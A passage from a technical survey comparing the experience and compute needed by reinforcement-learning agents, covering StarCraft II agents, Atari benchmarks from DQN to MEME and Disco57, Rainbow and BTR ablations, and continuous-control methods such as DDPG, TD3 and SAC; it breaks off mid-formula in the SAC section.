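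These results don't allow an efficiency ratio because the agents played different races on different maps against different people, and some had easier controls. TStarBot-X, for example, never used a camera, and in AlphaStar's tests, removing the camera raised an imitation agent's win rate against the Elite opponent from 87% to 96%. Official ratings would at least have provided a common scale, but Han and colleagues could not enter their agent on the server without the publisher's permission. The fairest comparison is with the failed copy of AlphaStar, which ran at TStarBot-X's scale, but it never reached the target strength, so it gives no ratio either.

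*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) eliminated the compute needed for self-play by training agents only on recorded human games. Its best agents won 90% of games against DeepMind's earlier imitation agent, a lead of about 380 Elo points. They achieved this gain with the same kind of data, but the result doesn't show how close such agents can come to the full AlphaStar.

### Language models in 2026

The newest StarCraft II agents rely on language models that companies trained for other purposes. In *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 sets the overall plan while a faster model picks the actions, at most one per second. With no training on StarCraft, the system won both its games against the Elite opponent, then lost to an opponent that could see the whole map. The models cost $3.71 per game on average. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) trained a language model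 to predict the results of actions, which raised an agent's win rate against the Elite opponent by 30 percentage points.

In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had coding agents write ordinary programs that play StarCraft II without help from a language model. In three attempts, GPT-6 Astra's programs won 12, 16 and 16 of 16 games against the Elite opponent, and 16, 5 and 12 against the hardest cheating opponent. Programs by the older Claude Fable 5 won no games against the hardest cheating opponent.

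StarCraft II agents that use language models take much less compute to build than AlphaStar, not counting the compute used to train the language models. But they have only beaten the game's built-in opponents, and AlphaStar could already beat one of these, Elite, in 96% of games after imitation learning alone.

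## Frames and compute needed for human-level Atari play

Atari agents are easier to compare than StarCraft II agents because researchers mostly test them on the same games, count their experience in frames and compare their scores with the same human scores. Atari results are therefore the best record of how much experience learning agents need.

### The 57 games and the human-normalized score

The Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2013, lets a program play games written for the Atari 2600 console. The standard set has 57 games. The agent sees the screen and chooses among up to 18 joystick actions. It normally repeats each choice for four frames, so at 60 frames a second it makes 15 decisions a second. Researchers usually train a separate copy of the agent for each game.

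Raw scores can't be averaged across games. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, gives the example of Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, and Chopper Command, where they can reach 999,900. Researchers therefore rescale each game:

human-normalized score = 100% × (agent's score − random score) / (human's score − random score)

The human score comes from a professional games tester. For Breakout, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists scores of 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the tester. An agent that scores 17 therefore has a human-normalized score of (17 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or 53%.

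The highest possible human-normalized score varies widely between games. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098, the human tester −4,337 and a perfect run −3,272, so no agent can get more than 108%. In Beam Rider, MuZero scored about 2,745%. That score adds 48 percentage points to MuZero's average over 57 games, while a perfect run in Skiing would add about 2.

### Typical games and every game

Many papers report the median to avoid this problem. With 57 games, the median is the 29th-highest score, so an agent can have a superhuman median while learning nothing in 28 games. MuZero's median was about 20 times the human score, yet it did no better than random play in Venture.

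A stricter standard is to beat the tester in every game. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reported the first agent to do this. The paper also used a capped mean, which counts any score above 100% as 100%, so an agent reaches 100% only if it at least matches the tester in every game. MuZero's capped mean was 90%.

The two standards can rank agents in opposite orders. One agent that Badia and colleagues tested had a median of 2,358% and beat the tester in 54 games. Agent57 had a lower median, 1,933%, but beat the tester in all 57.

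Even the stricter standard is lower than it sounds, because the tester's scores are far below the best human scores. Fan proposes using human world records instead. *GDI* (Fan, Xiao and Huang, 2021) reported an agent that broke 22 of the 57 records after 200 million frames. The 2015 paper on DQN, DeepMind's first agent for most of these games, used a looser definition of "human level", which was any score above 75% of the tester's. DQN passed that mark in 29 of the 49 games it played.

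### How DQN learns

DQN (deep Q-network) learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting a little less. Once the estimates are good, the agent can play by choosing the action with the highest Q.

Q-learning, a method from 1989, improves the estimates after each step with the update

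Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the agent estimates that moving left is worth 2.0. It moves left and scores 1 point, and its best action in the next state has an estimated value of 3.0. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97. If α is 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of the difference between 2.0 and 3.97, to about 2.2.

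DQN uses a convolutional network to estimate values because a table covering every possible screen would be far too large. Training repeats the following steps.

1. The network takes the last four screen images and outputs a Q value for each action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value but sometimes picks one at random, so that it keeps exploring.
2. The agent stores the state, action, reward and next state in a large replay memory.
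3. The learning program draws a random batch of old steps from this memory and computes the target for each one.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to bring Q(s, a) closer to the targets.

Successive frames look almost the same, so learning from them in order would pull the network towards whatever is happening at the moment. Replay reduces this effect and lets the agent learn from a rare event more than once. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that DQN did far worse without replay.

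The targets in step 3 come from a second copy of the network, called the target network, which stays fixed for thousands of updates before the program copies the current weights into it. Without this second network, raising the value of one state would also raise the value of the similar state that follows, which would raise the target again, and the estimates could grow without limit.

### From 200 million frames to 90 billion

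DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, which is 38.6 days of play at 60 frames a second. Dorner gives the figure as 38.6 hours, but this must be a misprint. Agent57's 47.6 years of play is about 10,800 times 38.6 hours, but Agent57 used only 450 times as many frames as DQN.

| Agent | Frames per game | Game time | Training time | Median score | Games above the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
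| DQN (2015) | 200 million | 38.6 days | 9.5 days | 79% | – |
| Ape-X (2018) | 22.8 billion | 12.0 years | 5 days | 434% | – |
| R2D2 (2018) | 37.5 billion | 19.8 years | 5 days | 1,921% | 52 |
| MuZero (2019) | 20 billion | 10.6 years | 12 hours | 2,041% | 51 |
| Agent57 (2020) | 90 billion | 47.6 years | – | 1,933% | 57 |

Ape-X made the largest jump in frames by separating playing from learning. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) ran 360 copies of the game on 360 processor cores, while a single GPU did the learning. The agents playing these copies explored to different degrees, from one that picked 40% of its actions at random to one that picked fewer than 0.1%. All sent their steps to one shared memory, and the learner drew the most surprising steps most often.

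Together the copies produced about 12,500 new steps a second, but the learner could process only about 9,700, so Ape-X learned from each step less than once on average. The number of frames is a poor guide to compute, because Ape-X used 114 times as many frames as DQN but still needed only one GPU, and for half as long.

When Horgan and colleagues also increased the number of copies from 8 to 256 while holding the number of learning updates fixed, scores on six games rose consistently. At least part of Ape-X's advantage therefore came from having more experience to choose from. DQN couldn't have used that much experience. It would have taken three years to process 22.8 billion frames at its original speed, and Dorner doubts, based on its learning curve, that more training would have helped.

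R2D2 added a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier steps that is no longer on the screen. Kapturowski reports in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that the agent quadrupled the previous best result and was the first to beat the human tester in 52 games.

### MuZero on Atari

MuZero beat R2D2's score in 42 of the 57 games with about half the frames. It used the same learned model and tree search as in Go, but with 50 simulations per decision instead of 800.

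Search during play mattered much less in Atari than in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations and the trained network played well with only one simulation. They suggest that the learned model is less accurate for Atari than for Go. Search seems to have helped mostly during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, a version trained by Q-learning with a network of the same size and no search improved more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

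MuZero trained in 12 hours, compared with 9.5 days for DQN, and Dorner calculates that it processed 1,900 times as many frames per second. Much of that speed came from hardware, because MuZero ran on tens of TPUs while DQN used one GPU.

A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames, a hundredth of what the main version used. It goes back to old games and repeats the search with the latest network, which gives better training targets from the same experience. It scored lower than the main version and saved little or no compute, since it also made a million updates and took 12 hours.

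Dorner estimates that the best median score rose about twice as fast with no limit on frames as it did at 200 million frames, and concludes that roughly half of the progress came from extra frames. The other half includes larger networks and more updates per frame as well as better algorithms.

### How Agent57 beat the tester in every game

DeepMind (2020) reports that every earlier agent of this kind had failed at four games: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of correct actions before scoring, so random exploration almost never finds a reward. In Skiing, each missed gate carries a five-second penalty that appears only in the final score, so the agent has to work out which of its early moves caused it.

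To encourage exploration, Agent57 adds a bonus for novelty to the game's own reward:

total reward = game reward + β × bonus

bonus = novelty within this game × min(max(L, 1), 5)

The first factor compares the current screen with those the agent has seen since the game began, and it shrinks as the agent returns to familiar places. L measures novelty over the whole of training. To compute it, the agent trains one network to predict the output of another network whose weights are random and fixed. A large prediction error indicates a screen that the agent has rarely seen.

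Suppose the novelty within the game is 0.2. If L is 3, the bonus is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If the agent has seen the screen often in earlier games and L is 0.5, the formula raises L to 1, so the bonus is 0.2. A screen therefore keeps some bonus in each new game, which encourages the agent to pass through familiar rooms on its way to new ones.

A strong exploration bonus helps in Montezuma's Revenge but distracts the agent in games where it can score easily. The best discount factor, γ, also varies by game. A penalty 1,000 decisions away keeps 0.004% of its weight with γ = 0.99 and 90% with γ = 0.9999. The higher value let R2D2 beat the human tester in Skiing, but using it for every game made training very unstable.

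Agent57 therefore learns 32 policies, each with its own β and γ. Before each game, a controller chooses one of them, favouring those that have scored well in recent games but still trying the others. During training, it uses scores from the last 160 games and makes half of its choices at random. Badia and colleagues also gave the game reward and the bonus separate networks, because a single network learned poorly when the two differed greatly in size.

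Agent57 beat the human tester in 51 games within 5 billion frames. The other six games took many more frames, with Skiing taking 78 billion. Most of the training therefore went into the last few games, and the median score across all 57 games doesn't reflect the resulting gains.

### MEME and the 200-fold saving

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEME, an agent based on Agent57 but designed to learn from less experience. MEME beat the human tester in all 57 games within 390 million frames, or 75 days of play, a 200th of the 78 billion frames Agent57 needed.

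MEME's most important change was to compute its targets with the current network instead of the target network. A target network keeps learning stable, but its targets are always out of date, so the effect of a rare reward spreads slowly. To keep learning stable without those targets, MEME ignores a step if the current estimate is already far from the target network's estimate and the update would push it further away.

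MEME also has 16 policies instead of Agent57's 32, and it trains all of them on every game played, while Agent57 trained only the policy that had played the game. MEME uses a deeper network and replays experience more often.

The factor of 200 compares each agent's slowest game, which was not the same game for both. In Skiing, Agent57's slowest, MEME needed 721 times fewer frames, or about 108 million. MEME's slowest game took 390 million frames. Across all the games, MEME needed 63 times fewer frames on average, and the smallest reduction was 9-fold, in Road Runner. The median reduction of 35-fold is the better estimate for a typical game.

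Kapturowski and colleagues tuned MEME's settings on eight of the 57 games, including Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Skiing and Solaris. The saving in frames on the hardest games may therefore be smaller for an agent that wasn't tuned on them. MEME still reached human level, in 505 million frames, when the game sometimes ignored the agent's choice and repeated its previous action, which stops agents from memorizing a fixed sequence of moves.

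The compute saving was probably much smaller than the saving in frames. MEME's learner processed about 39,000 steps a second while only 3,240 new steps arrived, so it used each step about 12 times. At the paper's reported average speed, 390 million frames take 8.4 hours per game on five TPU v4 chips. Replaying more often gave only moderate further savings in frames, and only in some games.

MEME also scored lower than Agent57 on typical games. After a billion frames, its median score was 1,185%, compared with Agent57's 1,933%. The same trade-off appears among agents limited to DQN's 200 million frames.

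| Agent at 200 million frames | Median score | Games above the tester |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 79% | – |
| MuZero Reanalyze (2019) | 731% | – |
| MuZero (2021 version) | 1,006% | 49 |
| Muesli (2021) | 1,077% | 52 |
| GDI (2021) | 1,146% | – |
| MEME (2022) | 848% | 54 |

Among agents given the same amount of experience, the best median score rose more than 14-fold in six years. The later agents also used larger networks and more computation per frame than DQN, so better algorithms account for only part of the rise.

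### Learning from two hours of play

A second benchmark, Atari 100k, allows only 100,000 decisions per game, which is 400,000 frames or 1.85 hours of play. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) describes this as about how long a person needs to become reasonably good. The benchmark uses 26 of the 57 games. It began with an agent called SimPLe, and other researchers soon disputed SimPLe's advantage over older methods.

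| Agent | Mean score, 26 games | Median score, 26 games |
|---|---|---|
| SPR (2020) | 70% | 42% |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 194% | 109% |
| BBF (2023) | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 243% | 129% |

An agent with so few rewards to learn from needs other things to predict. SPR, which builds on DQN, trains its network to predict its own internal representation of the next few screens, so the network learns from every step, even when the score doesn't change.

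EfficientZero extends MuZero with a similar prediction task, which gives the learned model more feedback. It also predicts the total reward over several steps, because the exact frame on which each reward arrives is often impossible to predict. It performed close to DQN's level on the same 26 games with a 500th of the frames. EfficientZero V2 extended the method to robot control and used a search based on Gumbel sampling, like the one that lets MuZero learn Go from very short searches.

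BBF extends SPR's method with a much larger network and trains on each step far more often, without using tree search. A network trained this much on so little data tends to overfit to its early experience, so BBF partly resets its weights at regular intervals and relearns from the replay memory.

All four agents are allowed the same number of frames, so they differ in how much computation they use per frame. For Q-learning agents, the number of steps processed in training is a rough measure of that computation.

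| Agent | New steps per game | Average uses of each step | Steps processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 50 million | 8 | 400 million |
| Ape-X | 5.7 billion | 0.8 | 4.4 billion |
| MEME, up to 390 million frames | 97.5 million | 12 | 1.2 billion |
| SPR | 100,000 | 64 | 6.4 million |
| BBF | 100,000 | 256 | 26 million |

BBF used 500 times less experience than DQN but processed only 16 times fewer steps. Its network is also much larger, and a count of its layers suggests that each pass takes roughly 80 times as much arithmetic as a pass through DQN's. If so, BBF used about five times as much training compute as DQN to learn from less experience.

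EfficientZero and its successor search before every decision and repeat the search on past game states to refresh the training targets, so each target can take dozens of runs of the network.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

EfficientZero V2 still held the record in July 2025, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*. A leader for 2026 is harder to name because new papers compare their agents with different baselines. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) combines BBF with MeanQ, a method that averages the estimates of several networks, and compares the result with BBF. The table in *NASDAQ* (2026) includes SPR and DreamerV3, an agent that trains inside a learned model of the game. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses DreamerV3 and several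 other agents that learn such models as baselines. *From Observations to Events* (2026) compares modified versions of two agents of that type with the originals.

These agents still perform unevenly across games. Combining MeanQ and BBF raised the score in Alien from 1,092 to 1,205 and in Amidar from 214 to 292. The human scores are 7,128 and 1,720, so the agent reached only about 15% of human level in each game. In Boxing, however, NASDAQ scored 75 against the human tester's 12, or 624% of human level, which alone adds 24 percentage points to a 26-game mean.

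NASDAQ and DreamerV3 also have different strengths. NASDAQ scored higher in Breakout (17 to 10), but DreamerV3 scored higher in Battle Zone (20,300 to 4,880). Choosing different games could easily reverse their ranking.

### Why the two benchmarks don't form one series

EfficientZero's 400,000 frames come from a different benchmark than DQN's 200 million and MEME's 390 million, so these figures don't show that human-level play now takes a thousandth of the experience it did in 2022. Dorner's chart of frames against median scores includes both benchmarks, with a note that the results below 10 million frames cover only 26 games.

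The 26 games are easier on the whole, and they include none of the four at which every agent before Agent57 failed. Kapturowski and colleagues argue that such a small budget encourages researchers to focus on games where exploration is easy, and they doubt that an agent starting from scratch could learn some of the other games in two hours.

The median also depends on which games are included. Suppose an agent beats the tester in 14 of the 26 Atari 100k games but would lose in the other 31 games of the full set. Its median is above human level on Atari 100k but below it on the full set, where it beats the tester in only a quarter of the games. MEME used 390 million frames to meet a different standard, beating the tester in all 57 games.

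Researchers can still compare agents across the two benchmarks by recalculating the older agents' scores on only the 26 games. Such a comparison shows that EfficientZero matches DQN's level of play in those games with 500 times fewer frames. It doesn't show how many frames EfficientZero would need for Montezuma's Revenge.

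## What each component of an Atari agent contributes

In the two years after DQN, researchers published many improvements to it, usually testing each one separately. In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) combined six of them in a single agent and then removed them one at a time.

### The six additions

- Double Q-learning corrects a bias in DQN's targets, which use the highest of several estimated values. The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, so the agent picks the next action with its current network but takes that action's value from the target network.
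- Prioritized replay draws a step from the replay memory more often if the network's last prediction for it was far off.
- A dueling network estimates the value of the state separately from how much better or worse each action is than average, then adds the two. What the agent learns from one action therefore also improves its estimates for the others.
- Multi-step returns add up the actual rewards of the next three steps before relying on an estimate, so the effect of a reward spreads back three steps per update instead of one.
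- Distributional values replace the single predicted value with a probability for each of 51 possible totals between −10 and 10. The agent can then distinguish a certain 4 from an even chance of 0 or 8.
- Noisy networks replace DQN's random actions with random noise in the weights. The agent learns how much of the noise to keep, so it can explore less in situations it knows well.

### What Rainbow gained and what the ablations showed

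After 200 million frames, Rainbow's median score over the 57 games was 223%, compared with 79% for DQN. Rainbow matched DQN's best median after 7 million frames. This is a 29-fold reduction in experience if DQN needed all 200 million frames to reach that median, and a smaller one if DQN levelled off earlier.

Rainbow also saved compute, unlike BBF. Every version that Hessel and colleagues ran took about 10 days, give or take 20%, to get through 200 million frames on one GPU. Rainbow's first 7 million frames took less than 10 hours.

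The ablations used six more versions of the agent, each trained on all 57 games with one component removed. The table compares these results with the gains from adding each component to a simpler agent. "Double DQN" is DQN with double Q-learning.

| Component | Median score when added to a simpler agent | Effect on the median of removing it from Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step returns | – | large drop |
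| Prioritized replay | 117% to 140% (double DQN) | large drop |
| Distributional values | 79% to 164% (DQN) | drop, but only after 40 million frames |
| Noisy networks | 79% to 118% (DQN) | drop |
| Dueling network | 117% to 151% (double DQN) | no significant change |
| Double Q-learning | 79% to 117% (DQN) | little change |

Multi-step returns and prioritized replay helped almost everywhere, and the full agent did better than either version with one of them removed in 53 of the 57 games. The effects of the other components varied more between games. Removing distributional values mostly hurt in games where the agent was near or above human level. Removing noisy networks caused large drops in several games and small gains in others. The dueling network had no effect on the median, but it seemed to help in games where the agent scored more than twice the human level and to hurt in some where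 the agent was still weak.

Hessel and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why double Q-learning hardly mattered in Rainbow. The agent's predicted returns were capped at 10, but the true returns were often higher, so it underestimated them. The cap probably prevented the overestimates that double Q-learning is meant to correct, and double Q-learning might matter more with a wider range.

### Why adding and removing give different answers

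Suppose a bare agent scores 80%. Adding either part A or part B raises the score to 120%, but adding both raises it only to 125%, because they mostly fix the same fault. Adding A to the bare agent therefore raises its score by 40 points, while removing A from the full agent lowers it by only 5. A researcher who tested only removals might discard both parts and lose 45 points.

Components can also depend on each other. Suppose adding C or D alone to the bare agent leaves its score at 80%, but adding both raises it to 130%. Removing either one from the full agent then lowers the score by 50 points. The two removals add up to 100 points, twice what the pair contributed.

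Both tests are correct, but removal shows which components a finished agent can do without, while addition shows which to try first on a simple agent. In the Rainbow table, adding the dueling network to double DQN gained 34 points and adding prioritized replay gained 23, yet removing prioritized replay from the full agent did far more damage than removing the dueling network. The gains from adding components come from several papers with different tuning, so the 11-point difference could easily be noise. The difference between the removals is much larger.

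Shapley values would avoid the choice between the two tests by averaging each component's contribution over every order of adding the components. But for six components, they require testing all 64 combinations. At 10 GPU-days per game, running each combination once on 57 games would take 100 GPU-years.

### The same test on small games

Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, estimated that the evidence for Rainbow took 34,200 GPU-hours to produce, based on five runs of five days on each of 57 games. The estimate covers one version of the agent and excludes tuning. They asked whether a laboratory with much less compute would have reached the same conclusions.

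They used four simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and MinAtar, a set of five Atari games shrunk to a 10 × 10 grid. The slowest control task took under two hours on an ordinary processor, so they could run each agent 100 times on the control tasks. They used ten runs for MinAtar. They added each component to DQN and, in separate tests, removed it from Rainbow.

Combining all six components again produced the best agent overall. But adding distributional values alone to DQN sometimes made it worse, as in the control task Acrobot and the MinAtar version of Freeway. Removing them from Rainbow sometimes improved it, as in MinAtar's Seaquest, though they seemed necessary for a good score in LunarLander, another control task. How much distributional values help therefore depends on both the game and the rest of the agent.

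Obando-Ceron and Castro also found a large gain from changing DQN's optimizer and loss function, which few people had questioned. DQN adjusts its weights with an optimizer called RMSProp and uses the Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight than squaring them would. On 60 Atari games, the Adam optimizer with squared errors did overwhelmingly better. With RMSProp, though, the Huber loss tended to do better than squared errors, so someone who changed only the loss in the original DQN would probably have rejected the change.

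Some of Rainbow's lead over DQN, including its 29-fold saving, probably comes from changes other than its six additions. Hessel and colleagues also switched to Adam, lowered the learning rate and started learning after 80,000 frames instead of 200,000. These changes don't affect the ablations, since all the versions used Adam.

### What a desktop computer can reach

Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond The Rainbow*, repeated the exercise with newer parts. Their agent, BTR, keeps most of Rainbow and makes six changes:

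- The Impala network, which has 15 convolutional layers with residual connections, replaces DQN's three convolutional layers.
- A pooling layer shrinks the convolutional layers' output, which removes 77% of the weights.
- Spectral normalization rescales the weights of a layer to limit how much the layer can amplify its input.
- Implicit quantile networks predict the distribution of total reward without Rainbow's limits of −10 and 10.
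- Munchausen learning lowers the reward for actions that the agent's own policy considers unlikely.
- The agent plays 64 copies of the game in parallel and learns from larger batches.

BTR trains on 200 million frames in 11.5 hours on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card. Rainbow took about 10 days in 2017, but Clark and colleagues put its training time at 35 hours, so faster hardware and code probably made training about seven times faster, and BTR's design made it about three times faster again. At BTR's speed, five runs on each of 57 games would take about 3,300 hours, a tenth of Obando-Ceron and Castro's figure for Rainbow. Training takes longer on older computers, mainly because the processor has to run 64 games at once. It took 52 hours on a computer with a 2019 processor.

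BTR's interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) was 740% on 60 games, and it at least matched the human score in 52 of them. Clark and colleagues compare this with 190% for Rainbow, but that figure seems to come from a simplified Rainbow that lacks three of the six components. On five test games, the simplified version scored 127%, the full Rainbow 358% and BTR 774%. Rainbow's training also treated each lost life as the end of a game, which makes learning easier, and BTR scored 1,218% when it also had information about lost lives. BTR's score on these games is therefore about six times that of the simplified Rainbow, but only about two to three times that of the full Rainbow.

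BTR still scores zero in Montezuma's Revenge because it has no special exploration method. MEME and DreamerV3 both reached 960% on the 60 games, but DreamerV3 took 7.7 days on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 0.9 days for BTR.

### Networks, normalization and replay

The Impala network was the most important of BTR's changes, whether measured by removing it from BTR or by adding it to Rainbow. Including it in BTR raised the interquartile mean on the five test games by 142%, which implies a score of about 320% without it. Rainbow with only the Impala network added reached 630%, so BTR's other changes together added only about 140 percentage points.

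| Version of BTR | Score in Phoenix |
|---|---|
| Complete | 330,000 |
| Without the Impala network | 21,000 |
| Without Munchausen learning | 184,000 |
| Without implicit quantile networks | 187,000 |
| Without spectral normalization | 296,000 |
| Without the pooling layer | 406,000 |

Other papers also report large gains from changing the network. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) changed only the layers that process the image in PQN, a fast Q-learning agent. The new version passed Rainbow's score after about 90 million frames, while the original PQN needed about 260 million. *Impoola* (2025) added an average-pooling layer to the Impala network and got better results on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. These changes reduce the experience an agent needs, but how much compute they save depends on how much arithmetic the new layers take.

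The evidence for normalization is weaker. The 10% drop in Phoenix without spectral normalization is within the margin of error. Adding layer normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs instead of its weights, raised BTR's score on the five games from 774% to 819%, with three runs per game. This is a useful gain for such a small change, but much smaller than the gain from the network.

A higher replay ratio raises the score but takes more compute. BTR makes 781,000 updates in 200 million frames, compared with Rainbow's 12.5 million. Its batches are eight times larger, so it uses each step about four times on average, compared with about eight for Rainbow. When Clark and colleagues removed the parallel games, BTR made more frequent updates with smaller batches and scored higher, but training took more than four times as long. Because the experiment changed both the number of updates and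 the batch size, it doesn't separate their effects. Anyone choosing components by score alone would have rejected both the parallel games and the pooling layer, although they make BTR practical on a desktop.

New learning rules still help, but less when added to a better agent. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) introduces a layer that shares value estimates between actions, as a dueling network does. With this layer, DQN reached its previous best score in 40% of the usual training time. An agent with implicit quantile networks, which has a higher baseline score, needed just over two-thirds of its usual training time to match its previous best.

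### A learning rule found by search

People designed all of these learning rules. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for a paper in *Nature*, describes how DeepMind had a computer find one instead. The rule is a neural network, called the meta-network, that starts with random weights. The search repeats three steps.

1. Many agents play different games. Each agent's network outputs a policy and a list of extra numbers that have no set meaning.
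2. The meta-network takes the agents' actions, rewards and outputs, and produces targets for the policy and the extra numbers. The agents adjust their weights towards these targets.
3. The search program measures how well the updated agents play, calculates how small changes to the meta-network's weights would have affected that, and adjusts those weights to make the agents learn better.

DeepMind then froze the meta-network and used it to train new agents from scratch. Some of the extra numbers had come to predict future events such as large rewards, although nobody had programmed the agents to predict them.

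Step 3 needs a lot of memory because the program has to trace the effect of each change through the agents' learning. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) cut the memory for such calculations more than tenfold and the time by up to 25%. An earlier rule, from *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, 2020), was discovered using only toy tasks but could train agents to play Atari games to some extent.

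DeepMind found one rule, Disco57, by searching on the 57 Atari games. Agents trained with it reached an interquartile mean of 1,386%, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper. This is well above the 960% of MEME and DreamerV3. However, the search used the same games, so the score doesn't show how well the rule works on new ones. The agents' large convolutional network may also explain part of the score, since BTR's ablations show how much a network can add. Disco57 also did well on Procgen, which is better evidence for the rule because the search didn't use Procgen.

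*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that the search produced the best version of Disco57 after about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in total. The search for a second rule, Disco103, used 103 environments and ran on 2,048 cores of Google's third-generation TPUs for 60 hours. That is about 123,000 core-hours, or 4% of what AlphaStar's league used on the same generation of chips. DeepMind has released Disco103, so anyone can train agents with it without repeating the search.

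The released rule, Disco103, doesn't always beat DQN. Gaspard trained small agents for 4 million steps on six tasks, including four Atari games in which the agents read the console's memory instead of the screen. Disco103 scored higher than DQN in Q*bert (874 to 409) and Seaquest (441 to 389), but DQN scored higher on the other four tasks, including Breakout (9.2 to 1.6). These agents were much smaller than DeepMind's and trained for far less time, so the test is weak evidence of how Disco103 performs at full scale.

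Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, found that the replay memory could account for an apparent advantage of the Disco103 rule. In a simple game of catching a falling object, Luo reversed the controls partway through training, and agents using Disco103 recovered better than DQN. When Luo gave DQN a replay memory of the same size as theirs, DQN recovered slightly better than the Disco103 agents.

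## Sample efficiency in simulated robot control

An Atari agent picks one of at most 18 joystick actions, while a robot controller has to choose a force for every joint from a continuous range. Researchers mostly study this problem in simulation, but they want methods that work on physical robots, so sample efficiency matters more here than in video games.

### Joint readings and camera images

Most of the work uses MuJoCo, a physics simulator that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of MuJoCo tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. In the simplest tasks, the agent receives three numbers and sets one control. In the hardest, which involve a simulated dog, it receives 223 numbers and sets 38 controls, according to *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026). An episode normally lasts 1,000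 steps, and the agent earns between 0 and 1 points per step, so the highest score is 1,000. A newer and harder set, HumanoidBench, uses a model of a commercial humanoid robot.

The agent can receive either the joint positions and speeds directly or only camera images. Learning from images is harder because the agent has to work out the robot's pose from pixels while learning to move. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods under both conditions. The paper's tables swap the labels of the means and medians, and the means below correct this.

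| Method | Mean score from joint readings (18 tasks, 500,000 steps) | Mean score from images (20 tasks, 1 million steps) |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG (2015) | 689 | – |
| D4PG (2018) | 733 | – |
| SAC (2018) | – | 226 |
| CURL (2020) | – | 525 |
| DrQ-v2 (2021) | – | 705 |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | 754 | 786 |

The mean score for agents using joint readings rose by only 65 points in eight years, because DDPG was already close to the maximum on many of these tasks. The mean more than tripled in five years for agents using images. Dorner also found shorter doubling times for images than for joint readings.

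### DDPG and the actor network

DQN selects each action by comparing the estimated values of all possible actions. The simulated dog has 38 controls, so allowing just three settings for each would give 3^38 actions, more than 10^18, which is too many to compare. Most methods for continuous control therefore train a second network, called the actor, to output an action directly, alongside the network that estimates values, called the critic.

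In DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the actor μ gives one action for each state. The critic Q learns from replayed steps, as in DQN, with the target

y = r + γ × Q′(s′, μ′(s′)),

where Q′ and μ′ are copies of the two networks that change slowly. The actor's weights θ then move in the direction

average of ∇_a Q(s, a) × ∇_θ μ(s), at a = μ(s).

The first factor measures how the critic's estimate changes with the action, and the second measures how the action changes with the actor's weights. If the actor sets a knee's force to 0.30, and the critic estimates a value of 5.0 at that force and 5.2 at 0.40, training raises the force. DDPG explores by adding random noise to its actions.

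### TD3 and overestimation

Training pushes the actor toward actions whose value the critic overestimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The higher estimate is 12 three-quarters of the time and 8 otherwise, so it averages 11. If the actor picks the action with the higher estimate, the training targets are 1 point too high on average, the same bias that double Q-learning corrects in DQN. If every update adds an error of 1 and γ is 0.99, the error can grow to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 points.

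TD3 (twin delayed DDPG, 2018) trains two critics and uses the lower estimate:

y = r + γ × min(Q₁′(s′, a′), Q₂′(s′, a′)).

In the example, suppose the second critic makes independent errors of the same size. When the first critic's estimate for the chosen action is 12, the second's is 12 or 8, so the lower of the two averages 10. When the first estimate is 8, the lower one is always 8. The overall average is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 = 9.5, which is half a point too low instead of one point too high. Underestimates do less harm because the actor moves away from actions that look bad, so the errors spread less.

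TD3 also adds a little noise to the action a′ in the target, so that the actor doesn't learn to exploit narrow spikes in the critics' estimates. It updates the actor half as often as the critics.

### SAC's entropy bonus

SAC (soft actor-critic) keeps the two critics but has the actor output a probability distribution over actions. It rewards the agent for staying unpredictable. The quantity to maximize is

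expected sum of γ^t × (r_t + α × H_t),

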